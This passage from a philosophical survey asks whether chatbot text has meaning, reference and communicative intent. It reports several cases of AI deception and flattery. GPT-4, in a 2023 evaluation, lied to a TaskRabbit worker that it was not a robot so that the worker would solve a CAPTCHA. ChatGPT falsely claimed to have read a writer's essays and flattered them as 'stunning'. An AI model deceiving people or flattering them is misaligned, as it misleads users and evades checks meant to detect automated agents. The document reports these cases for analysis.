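The studies Stone and Stojnić cite for separate word senses examined BERT, an older model trained to fill gaps in existing text. They show that a network can distinguish "racket" the noise from "racket" the sports equipment when it processes them. But writing a word also requires the decoder to draw a token, and both words use the same token. After "He noticed a weird", the network might give "racket" some probability because noises can be weird and some because sports equipment can be. The draw would then produce the spelling without settling which word it is. In most contexts one sense accounts for nearly all of the probability, and Stone and Stojnić's theory gives a clear answer. When the senses are more evenly balanced, it is not obvious that the network has selected either word.

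### From words to propositions

Stone and Stojnić hold that once a system has produced a word, the word has its ordinary meaning. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says that rats do. Her answer is false because "rats" still means rats, and she loses the point even if everyone can see that she slipped.

On this view, a chatbot's output has its ordinary meaning if it accords with linguistic conventions, even if the chatbot does not take part in them. Taking part requires intentional coordination, according to a standard account by David Lewis, and Stone and Stojnić do not claim that chatbots coordinate intentionally. Similarly, a chess program does not intend to follow the rules of chess, but its opponent is entitled to treat its output as moves.

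They also answer Kripke's aardvark example without appealing to intentions. They say the aardvark's owner has coined a second name with the same spelling. If "Napoleon" were a single name with two bearers, "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" could be about the emperor and the aardvark at once, but it cannot be read that way.

It is harder to explain what a new name refers to by its history, because it has no history of use. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure and describe him. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight" who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that it could do so only if GPT-4 intended it to. Stone and Stojnić reply with an imaginary friend who writes much the same thing but has Paul Barras in mind and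 has muddled the history. They judge that the friend's text is still about Robespierre. This is less convincing than the quiz example. Lucy's claim was about Peano even though her only belief about him was true of Gödel, so one could equally say that the friend has made false claims about Barras.

Pronouns raise a more general difficulty, since the speaker's intention is usually thought to decide whom "she" or "him" refers to. Stone and Stojnić argue that linguistic rules decide it, through the relations that connect the parts of a discourse. In "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there", readers take the second sentence to explain the first. If the second sentence is "He likes spinach", they look for an explanation and cannot find one. These relations also affect whom a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting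 to the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence compares two similar acts. Stone and Stojnić model this with a running list of the people and things under discussion, ordered by prominence. Each word updates the list, and a pronoun refers to the highest entry that fits its gender and number.

Stone and Stojnić use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler to argue that these relations are more than clues to what the speaker has in mind: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers find the sentence odd, as if the speaker had got Reagan's gender wrong. If they were only looking for a sensible intention, they would settle on Thatcher, the only woman in the sentence. Even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher, it still sounds like a mistake. The parallel between the two clauses behaves like a rule, which people cannot set aside just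 because it gives a silly result.

The rule determines what the pronoun refers to only after something has determined how the clauses are related. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" allows two relations, and Stone and Stojnić treat it as two structures that share the same words. So there must be a fact about which structure a speaker or a chatbot has produced, just as there must be a fact about which "racket" it is. Their theory suggests looking at the process that produced the sentence, which for a language model means finding out whether the network represents Liz's poke as a reaction to the tickling or as a parallel to it when it writes "him".

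### Meaning as a low bar

Stone and Stojnić call meaning a "low bar". They imagine three chatbots that give Guinzburg the same replies. Human workers operate the first and mean every word. The second retrieves passages from existing documents and joins them with simple paraphrasing techniques, and nobody would credit it with goals. The third is a language model. A theory that requires intentions has to treat the three differently, and its supporters disagree about the third. Stone and Stojnić say the text has the same meaning in all three cases.

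They also doubt that following the stricter theories would produce a better chatbot. If engineers became convinced that a chatbot cannot refer to anything with a pronoun, ChatGPT could no longer tell Guinzburg that it had not mentioned Madonna or Instagram "because I never saw them". It would have to replace "them" with "specific references like Madonna or Instagram", which would make the reply longer but no less misleading.

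Text can be meaningful and still deserve criticism. ChatGPT called one of Guinzburg's essays "stunning" without having retrieved it, and Stone and Stojnić can condemn the remark because "stunning" has its ordinary meaning there. They would object to over-the-top flattery even from a future system that could judge prose and admired hers, because such flattery encourages people to overrate the tool and use it compulsively. ChatGPT also offered, unasked, to write a paragraph of her letter to the agent, and an offer like this can be manipulative without containing a falsehood.

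### Reference through the history of words

The argument for relying on histories of use predates chatbots, and *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) presents it for computer scientists. Its main example is Luke, a logic student who makes the same mistake about Peano as Lucy and sends it in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, but ants that happen to trace the same sentence in the sand have said nothing. The difference, according to Mandelkern and Linzen, is that Luke belongs to a speech community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

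An example from Putnam supports this view. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. It refers to them partly because she relies on experts to tell the two trees apart.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that the history of the words in a model's training text can fix what those words refer to, even if the network has no access to that history. They think the question is whether the model belongs to the speech community. They give reasons to think it does, chiefly that chatbots use language in ordinary ways, but say they have no decisive argument.

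They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably say that his words refer. This suggests that words can refer even if their user's only contact with the world is through text. However, Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so the example does not show that a system without wants or intentions could refer.

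People who think history fixes reference can also answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from English*. They can accept that models trained on English and on English* would be identical and still say that the models' outputs differ in meaning, as "water" does between Earth and the planet with XYZ. The example is a problem only for people who think the meaning must be inside the network.

Mandelkern and Linzen allow that intention may play a role. They reject the idea that speakers refer to whatever fits their beliefs, since Luke would then have referred to Gödel. They find it more plausible that a speaker needs a "lightweight" intention to use a word in line with its history in the community. Children can have this intention without being able to describe it or knowing what a speech community is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models can have it too. Stone and Stojnić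 do not require even this lightweight intention.

In reply, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a general intention to conform may settle which language someone is speaking, but not which of the two meanings of "bat" she is using. They consider the specific intentions they require lightweight too. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether a network could have an intention than about how demanding an intention has to be.

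Steffen Koch uses a causal theory inspired by Kripke to argue that names in model output refer to what they ordinarily refer to, and suggests that the same holds for words for natural and social kinds. Other philosophers doubt that a model's output is connected to a name's history. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of a name are connected to human chains of communication, although it defends the meaning of the output on other grounds. It is debatable whether adjusting a network's parameters to fit many people's uses of a name counts as picking up the name from them.

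### Theories that need no speaker's intention

Grindrod thinks much of the debate wrongly starts from theories of how mental states come to be about things. On one such theory, a frog's internal state is about flies because it helps the frog catch them, which is what natural selection shaped its brain, eyes and tongue to do. The first phase of a language model's training rewards only the prediction of words, so the network does not seem to acquire a comparable function that involves the world. Post-training might supply one, but Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal part of the training should make the difference. He proposes applying theories of linguistic meaning instead, since speakers can rely on a language that already exists. He draws on the philosopher Emma Borg's point that even if people needed intentions to set up linguistic conventions, it does not follow that they need one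 each time they follow a convention.

Grindrod's first example is Gareth Evans's theory of names. Evans thought that a community maintains a naming practice for each name, a body of publicly available information associated with the bearer. Producers add to this information through their own dealings with the bearer, while consumers get it from others, as everyone now does with Aristotle. Consumers still use the name in the fullest sense. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. They can supply and rephrase the information that goes with a name, and even early models did fairly well at classifying names as those of people, places or organisations. This keeps part of the sceptics' view, because a model's use of names depends on people who have dealt with the bearers directly.

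Evans also required the speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because two people can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement. He mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what happens after an utterance can help to determine its reference. If a chatbot mentions "Muhammad" and goes on to talk about boxing, the later text could settle which Muhammad the name refers to, though a reply can end before anything settles this.

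Ruth Millikan's theory goes further, because it does not require the speaker to have any particular mental state. She holds that words and grammatical forms survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. The function of declarative sentences, for example, is to produce beliefs in hearers. A sentence gets its function from the history of sentences like it, even when it fails to perform that function. The ants' sentence lacks this function because the usefulness of the words had nothing to do with their appearance in the sand. Grindrod suggests that usefulness does help explain why a language model writes a word, since the network has learned where people use it. He denies this of a simple program that picks each word based only on the previous one. The boundary between the two seems blurred, because the simple program also repeats patterns that people found useful, though it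 captures much less about why they used them.

In *Do Language Models Communicate?*, Perez Leon (2024) argues against Bender and her colleagues that communication can involve communicative intent but does not require it. She says this intent is often absent or unreliable. The station employee who does not care whether passengers believe her announcements would be a human example. Perez Leon also denies that communication must refer to the real world, since people communicate about hypothetical and unreal things. They do, but readers of a story about an imaginary train know what trains are from real ones. Drawing on Jacques Derrida, she treats understanding as reaching the best guess or interpretation, and concludes that models could be said to communicate and to understand. Stone and Stojnić do not claim that models do either, so someone who finds her concept of understanding too weak can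 still accept their view of the text.

### Do words refer at all?

Baggio and Murphy are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in the minds of language users. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, they accept Mandelkern and Linzen's argument from history for names and words like "water", but object that most words are different. If the history of "democracy" or "mathematics" leads back to anything, they say, it leads to concepts, not to things in the world. This objection narrows Mandelkern and Linzen's claim about reference, but it is less of a problem for Stone and Stojnić, whose theory lets a word inherit whatever meaning the conventions give it.

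Baggio and Murphy also object that tokens do not have histories. GPT-4's tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and nobody ever coined "lessness" as a word. Stone and Stojnić's comparison with speech is a fair answer, since hearers also start from a signal that is not divided into words. Baggio and Murphy then imagine a model trained on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think its output would obviously have no philosophical significance, however fluent. Mandelkern and Linzen's theory predicts the same result, because ant trails have no history of use.

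Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that words never refer. People refer by using words, which requires intentions and a mental model of the world. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same kind of visual data, and the difference lies in what the reader's mind does with it. If that is right, Luke's word "Peano" refers no more than a chatbot's does, although Luke can refer to Peano and the chatbot cannot.

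Even so, Baggio and Murphy want to be able to call a chatbot's claims false. They worry that treating its text as meaningless would leave truth to a contest between interpreters. They suggest that the text can be about something without referring to it. On this view, an AI system's summary of research on electrons is about electrons because it would be if a person had written it. This gives critics of chatbots most of what they need. But what the ants traced would also have been about Peano if a person had written it, so the test needs a restriction that excludes the ants, such as a requirement about the text's history.

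### "That", "here" and "I"

Baggio and Murphy's best examples are words whose reference depends on the speaker's situation. They ask what location "here" could refer to when a language model produces it, and who "us" and "them" could be when the model has nobody in mind. Grindrod agrees that this area needs much more work. Philosophers who deny that intentions settle what such words refer to usually appeal to pointing, intonation or what people can see around them, and a language model has little or no access to these. Intonation matters even in Stone and Stojnić's example about Thatcher. Heavy stress on "her" can make the sentence about Thatcher after all, but ordinary written text does not show stress.

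Even without a speaker's intent, the surrounding text can often determine what a word refers to. Guinzburg had been discussing her essays, so ChatGPT's "those pieces" could refer to them. The word "you" can also refer to someone the speaker didn't have in mind. Stone and Stojnić mention a billboard reading "Jesus loves you", which addresses each passing motorist although whoever put it up has never met them.

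"I" is more difficult. By convention it refers to whoever is speaking or writing, but with a chatbot that could be, for example, the network, the whole product or the character that the text presents. ChatGPT's statement to Guinzburg, "I am actually reading them", was false of all of these, because nothing had retrieved the essays. The choice does matter for its statement to her about Medium posts, "I can usually pull the text". That might be true of a product that includes a tool for fetching web pages, but it cannot be true of the network alone, which only computes probabilities for tokens.

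Grindrod is attracted to a proposal by Michaelson and Ethan Nowak that a word like "that" can have more than one content on the same occasion. One content depends on what the speaker had in mind, and another on what is publicly available. A chatbot's "that" could then have only the public content. The proposal provides a referent when the public content is clear, but not when the conversation leaves open what "that" refers to.

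Suppose a passenger tells a chatbot that she is at York station and wants to get to London this morning, and it replies, "The 9.15 is delayed, but it is quick, so I would wait here." If any of these theories is right, the reply doesn't need a speaker for "delayed" to have its meaning, for the grammar to hold, or for "but" and "so" to connect the clauses. If the 9.15 is on time, the reply is wrong, whatever produced it. "The 9.15", "it" and "here" also refer clearly, because the passenger has mentioned York and this morning. If she had not said where she was, "here" would probably refer to nothing.

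"Quick" is more doubtful, because the reply leaves out what the train is quick compared with. Stone and Stojnić think that conventions also govern how people settle such standards in conversation, but admit they have yet to work this out for chatbots. "I would wait" is the most doubtful part, because it describes what somebody would do on the platform, where neither the network nor the product could ever be. The passenger can still take it as advice to wait, but it is unclear whether the words express anything true or false about a speaker.

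## The view that the meaning is borrowed from authors, designers or fictional characters

Someone who agrees with Grice that meaning begins with people's intentions can still accept that chatbot text is meaningful without thinking the chatbot has intentions. Similarly, passengers can use a photocopied timetable to find out when trains leave because somebody wrote the original, even though the photocopier has no intentions. For chatbot text, the intention could come from the people who wrote the training text or the people who built the system. Some writers instead attribute it to a fictional character whose lines the system produces.

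### What a new sentence can inherit

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, trace the meaning of a model's output to the people who wrote the training text. They call this view "bibliotechnism" and base it on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are cultural technologies, which pass on what people have already said, as printing presses and libraries do. Bibliotechnism adds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

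When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. Lederman and Mahowald call this basic meaning, and stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce it. The same word in the 423rd copy of the third printing has derived meaning, because a causal chain links it to what the biographer wrote. Nobody has to supervise the chain. If a page flies into a faulty photocopier and gets copied by accident, the word on the copies still refers to Shakespeare.

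A language model, however, writes sentences that aren't copied from an existing text. Lederman and Mahowald approach this problem through n-gram models, simple programs that choose each word based on what followed the previous n − 1 words in the training text. If n is about 1,000, the program copies long stretches of its training text, as a photocopier would.

A unigram model (n = 1) ignores the preceding words altogether. In effect, it picks a word at random from the training text, copies it, and repeats. Each "Shakespeare" it copies refers to the poet. But it gives the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" the probability

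P(Shakespeare) × P(was) × P(born) × P(in) × P(1564)

and it gives the same probability to those five words in any other order. If the sentence does appear, that is a fluke. Lederman and Mahowald judge that it has no meaning as a sentence, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of one. The words have originals, but the "glue" that binds words into a claim is missing.

A bigram model (n = 2) predicts each word from only the word before it. It therefore gives "plays" the same probability, P(plays | wrote), after "Shakespeare wrote" as after "Mozart wrote". Lederman and Mahowald allow that some of its short phrases may be meaningful, but think its longer sentences probably are not.

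They then imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with one drawn at random from the training text. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might return "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it says something about Plato. The name comes from one part of the training text and the rest of the sentence from another, and the program reliably preserves the grammatical structure of its input.

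Lederman and Mahowald think that language models also transmit something that holds sentences together, which they suggest is intelligibility. A string is intelligible if somebody could understand it in line with the conventions of the language. This requires more than grammar, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but not intelligible. As a rough test of whether a model is sensitive to intelligibility, they ask what it would write after different kinds of training. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly write intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

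On this account, the new sentence inherits only the results of earlier intentions, namely meaningful words and ways of combining them. It doesn't inherit an intention to convey what it says, since nobody intended to convey that Plato was born in 1564. Bibliotechnism therefore avoids the three-claim puzzle by weakening the second claim. For the text to be meaningful, somebody must have had communicative intentions, but those intentions need not have been about this particular sentence.

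The comparison with copying is weaker for more complex models. When a unigram model copies the word "bat", there is one original, which was about either an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A more complex model has no single original, because training fits its parameters to all the uses of "bat" together. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could ask which of those uses passes on its meaning. "A bat is stuck in the window" is intelligible either way, so intelligibility does not answer the question. Bibliotechnists would need a further fact about how the network processed the word, such as the separate patterns for different senses that Stone and Stojnić rely on.

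### Names that nobody has used before

A newly invented name has no earlier uses to inherit its meaning from. When Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure, it apparently made up the name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. If the name was new, no use of "Marion Starlight" in the training text referred to him.

Lederman and Mahowald consider a second case more powerful. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and describes the picture using those names. Nobody could have referred to these parts before, because they did not exist. Lederman and Mahowald do not report running this test, but they cite experiments in which models drew pictures in code and manipulated the pictures' parts, and they consider the test well within the models' abilities.

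The user who wrote the prompt might supply the missing intention, perhaps by intending "Marion Starlight" to refer to whoever best fits the description. Lederman and Mahowald respond with a case in which a program that feeds random prompts to a model happens to produce this one. They think the model's answer would still refer to Robespierre, although no user intended anything. But the case is strange, and someone who thinks meaning needs a person somewhere in the exchange may disagree.

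Readers might supply the meaning instead, which Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising option for bibliotechnists. Cappelen and Dever propose that the right interpretation is the one from which readers learn most. On this principle, writing produced by the wind has no meaning, because it is too random to teach anybody anything. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and the croak happened to sound like "rain". English speakers could learn about the weather from the croak, even though the frog would not be speaking English.

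Bibliotechnists could also deny that the invented names refer, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this. It would be a smaller concession than calling all of a model's text meaningless, because the words around "Marion Starlight" would keep their inherited meaning, and a reader could still work out that they describe Robespierre.

A name might also enter a language without an intention. Stone and Stojnić hold that people coin words through conventional operations in discourse, which the language faculty carries out mechanically. If a model writes that it will call the roof in its picture "Zib", it introduces the name with existing words used in an established way. The new name might then get its reference from the convention for naming things, and so indirectly from earlier speakers. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that anyone who denies that models have attitudes needs a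 theory of this kind. They point out that the problem disappears if models have intentions, as interpretationism allows, and count this as some evidence that models have them.

### What designers can intend in advance

The builders of older programs clearly had intentions about what the programs' messages would mean. The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and receive messages from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message is about only one of them, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The father meant himself when he wrote the name on a form, and the programmers and employees set up the system that passes his use of the name on to the messages. The essay attributes the reference to an intention that the bank and its customers share.

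Some philosophers conclude that traditional text-generating systems can be proxies for the people who together design, develop and deploy them. Stone and Stojnić credit Nickel (2013) and Green and Michel (2022) with analysing and defending this idea. On this view, when a station display reads "The 9.15 is delayed", the rail company is telling passengers this through the display. The idea can also cover more elaborate programs, such as those that turn a weather simulation into a written forecast. Their designers decide which data the text has to report and which words report them, so the designers have intentions about a sentence's content even if they never see the sentence.

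Stone and Stojnić reply that chatbots are different, since no engineer decided what ChatGPT should write to Amanda Guinzburg and no rules connect its wording with what it conveys. Its behaviour comes from automatic optimisation of the network's parameters, and engineers complain that the result is hard to analyse and control. OpenAI therefore did not mean, through ChatGPT as its proxy, that one of Guinzburg's essays was "stunning".

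The reply is less persuasive when a company gives a chatbot specific material. Suppose a rail company connects a model to its live timetable and instructs it to report delays. The choice between "late" and "delayed" may be left to the model, but the company has determined where the content should come from and what the message is for. It is reasonable to call the model the company's proxy when it accurately reports a delay, but less reasonable when it goes on to recommend a café.

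*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* tries to cover the remaining cases by appealing to the designers' more general intention to build a system that gives true and relevant answers. On this account, the designers succeeded, and giving such answers is the system's proper function, in Ruth Millikan's terms. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" likewise states a truth without having any intentions, because its makers designed it to. The paper treats a chatbot's training text only as a source of data about word sequences, much as somebody might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books argue.

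If an exact duplicate of a language model came into existence by accident, it would produce the same sentences but, according to the essay, no truths. Its output would be like the stanza that the wave left on the beach. This gives the designers a role that they lack in Stone and Stojnić's theory. However, the duplicate was also never trained on text, so the example does not show whether its output lacks truths because it has no designers or because it has no training history.

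In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch gives design a more specific role. He accepts Kripke's requirement that someone who picks up a name must intend to keep its reference. Later uses require only that the speaker have no conflicting intention. Koch argues that people need the initial intention because they are free to depart from a naming practice, as someone does by naming a pet aardvark "Napoleon". On his view, a language model lacks this freedom because its builders designed it to use words as its training text uses them, so its design preserves reference as the intention does in people.

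Mitchell Green thinks language models need less than this. If he pronounces a Swahili sentence that he does not understand, but treats its first word as a noun and its second as a verb, he has still produced Swahili words with their usual meanings. J. L. Austin called such an act phatic. Green argues that language models can perform phatic acts because they are sensitive to grammar. Koch objects that a phatic act requires an intention to produce words of the language. A competent speaker whose cough sounds exactly like "go" has not said "go". Green could answer that design can stand in for this intention too, but he would then rely on the kind of assumption about design that he criticises in Koch.

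A general intention can cover cases that nobody foresaw. Lederman and Mahowald mention a thermometer precise enough to report a temperature that no one has ever thought about. But the thermometer's maker set a rule by which each reading indicates a temperature, and a chatbot's makers have no comparable rule for its sentences. At most, they intend its English to mean what English ordinarily means, so most of the explanation has to come from the conventions of English, as it does for Stone and Stojnić.

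Lederman and Mahowald also object that designers can build the same model for different reasons. They find it odd to say that if one team builds it to measure how probable sentences are and another builds it as a chatbot, only the chatbot's text is meaningful. A defender of design intention could accept this result, since a thermometer and an identical glass ornament also differ in function. The harder problem is identifying a chatbot's function. Its designers may want true answers, but post-training rewards answers that raters prefer, and non-expert raters often prefer a convincing answer that supports their own mistake. When ChatGPT flattered Guinzburg, it did something that its training had probably encouraged, though its makers presumably didn't want it.

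### Caesar, Genghis Khan and the helpful chatbot

When the chatbot tells the passenger at York "I would wait here", the "I" doesn't seem to refer to its authors or designers, but it might refer to a character. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan suggests thinking of conversations with a chatbot as role-play, and the data scientist Colin Fraser describes the user as writing a document jointly with the model. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang cites both and develops the idea into an argument in his essay *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026.

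Chiang begins with the prompt "The following is a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan". A language model will continue it with a coherent dialogue, in which the two men may recount their achievements in a language neither of them spoke. Nobody would think the computer had recreated them. Chiang then changes the speakers to a helpful AI chatbot and a user. The model again writes both parts, and both speakers are still fictional. Finally, the software stops the model at each of the user's turns and lets a person type instead. Chiang says the chatbot is still exactly as fictional as the Caesar in the first dialogue, even though the person may feel that she is talking to somebody.

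Chiang's argument is about consciousness. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness*, a reply on Substack, objects that people who take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously usually have in mind whatever produces the text, not the chat window. The same objection applies to intention. Shakespeare had intentions when he wrote Caesar's lines, although the character had none. Whatever produces a chatbot's text could likewise have an author's intentions even though the chatbot is a character, unless, as some argue, a program that runs once per token cannot be a speaker at all.

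Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) quotes another of Chiang's comparisons. He says that if a language model might be conscious, then minds might lie dormant in every Microsoft Word document that contains a conversation. But a transcript of two people talking contains no minds either, and its sentences still came from people who meant them. Chiang makes a separate argument about what produces the text in *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* (2026), where he holds that a program without a physical or virtual body could not have desires. He would not believe that a program wanted to communicate unless engineers had already built others that could survive like a lizard and handle new situations like a mouse. The dialogue between Caesar and Genghis Khan does not support this requirement.

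Companies also help write the character. Anthropic published an 84-page "constitution" that describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, and Chiang compares it to a character sheet for a role-playing game. He describes an automated process that checks the model's sentences against the document and adjusts the model to make them more consistent with it. So someone did intend the character to be honest and helpful. But a character sheet specifies almost none of the character's lines, and a list of values doesn't determine what "here" refers to in a reply about trains.

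### Whether a fictional intention can fix a meaning

Suppose a character in a novel says, "A bat is stuck in the window." If the novelist was thinking of an animal, Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that her intention fixes the word's meaning. They can't appeal to the character's intention in the same way, because he has only the intentions that the novelist and the text have given him. If neither has settled which kind of bat he means, he has no private thought that could settle it.

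Unlike a character in a novel, a chatbot's character may have no author who decided what it intends by most of its lines. Readers have to infer its intentions from the lines, which they can do only if the words already mean something. The character's fictional intentions therefore cannot be the original source of the words' meaning, but they can still help settle details such as what a word refers to. If the character has been giving advice about York station, readers can take its next "here" to refer to York, just as they would in a story.

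Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that chatbot output has no literal meaning. Yet people use chatbots in customer service and healthcare, and trusting one may sometimes be more rational than trusting a person. Mallory explains this by treating conversations with chatbots as a kind of make-believe in which the output is a prop. This resembles Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of the reader who pretends that an English speaker made the ant's trail. In both cases the reader does the pretending, so neither account relies on a character's intentions.

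Chiang does not seem to need the claim that the words are meaningless. He discusses an experiment in which Claude, faced with an ethical dilemma, wrote that it could not "in good conscience" express a view it believed to be false and harmful. Coming from Claude, he writes, this means as much as the recording "Your call is important to us", and maybe less. But callers resent the recording because they understand it and think it is untrue. They miss having somebody who means it, so Chiang's comparison denies that Claude's words have speaker meaning, but not that they have sentence meaning.

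Fiction also fits badly with how people use chatbots' replies. Stone and Stojnić cite the columnist Ezra Klein, who needed a camp for his children on two odd days. GPT-5 gave him almost a dozen real options, and he enrolled the children in one. Someone who tried to book a place at a summer camp in a novel would have misunderstood the novel, but Klein made no such mistake, because he had asked for real camps and invented ones would have been a bad answer. Similarly, a made-up court case does no harm in a legal thriller, but lawyers have got into serious trouble for giving courts references that chatbots made up.

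People can take a frog's croaking as a sign of rain and act on it, but that does not make the croaking language. Klein, however, relied on the names of the camps and on the reply's claims about them, which he could check. Even if a character "wrote" the list, its usefulness to him depended on whether the names referred to the camps they ordinarily refer to and whether the claims were true in the real world.

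Role-play makes more difference to who is responsible. Suppose a pilot in a flight simulator reports an engine fire over the radio, as the exercise requires, and a wiring mistake sends the message to a real control tower. The controllers would be right to clear a runway, but they should blame whoever connected the simulator to the tower rather than accuse the pilot of lying. Chiang has a similar complaint about companies that sell chatbots. He thinks these companies encourage users to forget that they are dealing with a character, and that a customer who delegates a decision to the character is trying to off-load accountability for it.

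## The view that language models have communicative intentions of their own

Someone who finds chatbot text meaningful, and who agrees with Grice that meaning needs an intention, can hold that the chatbot itself, rather than an author, a designer or a character, intends to communicate. This view solves the three-claim puzzle by denying that chatbots lack communicative intentions.

An exchange from a 2023 test of GPT-4 can suggest that language models have communicative intentions of their own. During an evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, the model sent a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, a request for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not, and that a vision impairment made the images hard to see. When the testers prompted it to explain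 its reasoning, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. If a person had sent the reply, we would say that the sender intended the worker to believe in the impairment, and to believe in it because the sender had said so.

### From answering to intending

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, list that episode among many examples of how people ordinarily describe chatbots, and they think such descriptions are literally true. Their Whole Hog Thesis is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans. They hold that it makes assertions and gives commands, and that these reflect what it believes, wants and plans. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that most writers on the subject argue about particular mental capacities, whereas Cappelen and Dever attribute a whole range of them to ChatGPT and take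 no position on consciousness.

They start from simple observations. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and you tell it that Gareth Evans did, it acknowledges the mistake and changes its answer. To these observations they add a network of links between mental features. The links that lead to intentions are:

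1. Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, and speech acts are actions.
2. Anything that performs actions has intentions, which set the goal of the actions and shape their form.
3. Anything that has intentions has the goal of realising them.

Other links lead from understanding questions to knowing what words mean, and from reliably correct answers to knowledge and belief.

Cappelen and Dever offer these links as evidence, not as definitions. They say that answering a question is strong evidence of an intention, though other evidence could outweigh it. They therefore think they can ignore thought experiments like Bender and Koller's octopus, which show at most that a system could converse without having a mind. Similarly, if you see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, you conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility that he is innocent should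 not make you less confident. On their view, a critic has to identify a feature that the octopus lacks, show that minds need it, and show that chatbots lack it too.

Cappelen and Dever argue against people who accept that Claude answers questions but deny that anything else follows. They imagine Adam, who asks Claude for the capital of Spain and agrees that its answer is right, but denies that it knows the answer. They object that teachers set exams because correct answers show what students know, so Adam needs a reason to treat Claude differently. Without one, Claude's correct answers look like a series of flukes, and he has no basis for deciding whether to consult it again.

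The more common objection is that Claude only seems to answer. Cappelen and Dever think this objection gets the order of investigation wrong. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask Mandarin speakers to talk to her. We don't start with a theory of what a language is, and linguists still disagree about what the rules of any language look like. Like Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever reject the argument that a chatbot is just autocomplete, pointing out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player.

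Cappelen and Dever also argue that people are extremely good at detecting minds, with a success rate they would put at well over 99 per cent. People hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. The obvious counterexample is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn its users' statements into questions. They say that it fooled people only briefly, if at all. In one transcript, a vice-president who did not know he was talking to a program called the exchange ridiculous after the program had produced four sentences.

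However, people acquired this track record in a world where almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that if we detect minds by detecting people, our record is weak evidence about minds in anything else. They reply that we do not seem to rely on human appearance, since we readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. But those creatures still talk and act like people, and engineers train language models to write like people. Someone who finds Jones with the knife should become less confident that he is a killer on learning that he is an actor on a film set, because the scene would look the same whether or not he had killed anybody. Similarly, a network fitted to human conversations would be likely to produce text that looks like answers whether or not it intended anything.

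This weakens the evidence that chatbots have intentions, but it doesn't show that they have none. Cappelen and Dever point out that nobody knows how to explain everything a chatbot does by text prediction alone, just as nobody knows how to explain everything a person does by brain activity. A network might also have learned to imitate intentional writing by acquiring something like intentions. But whether it did depends on what happens inside the network, and Cappelen and Dever say that their conclusions don't rely on how ChatGPT works internally.

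### Which intention it would be

Stone and Stojnić object that rethinking mental states to fit chatbots raises as many questions as it answers, and that Cappelen and Dever do not explore what a chatbot's communicative intentions would be. Cappelen and Dever have an answer of sorts in their example of a biologist, who can find some frogs and study what they are like long before anybody has a theory of what makes an animal a frog.

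This reply is adequate for the claim that chatbots have intentions of some kind. It is less adequate for the claim that they have communicative intentions, because Grice said what he took those to be. Even if Claude's answer is an action, and Claude therefore intends to answer, Claude could still lack the intention Grice described. A station employee lacks it when she reads out departures over the loudspeaker without caring whether passengers believe her.

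Cappelen and Dever could add another link to their network, since people who tell somebody something usually want that person to believe it. Stone and Stojnić's doubts about reward models are a reason to think chatbots are an exception, because these models may favour certain words rather than any particular proposition.

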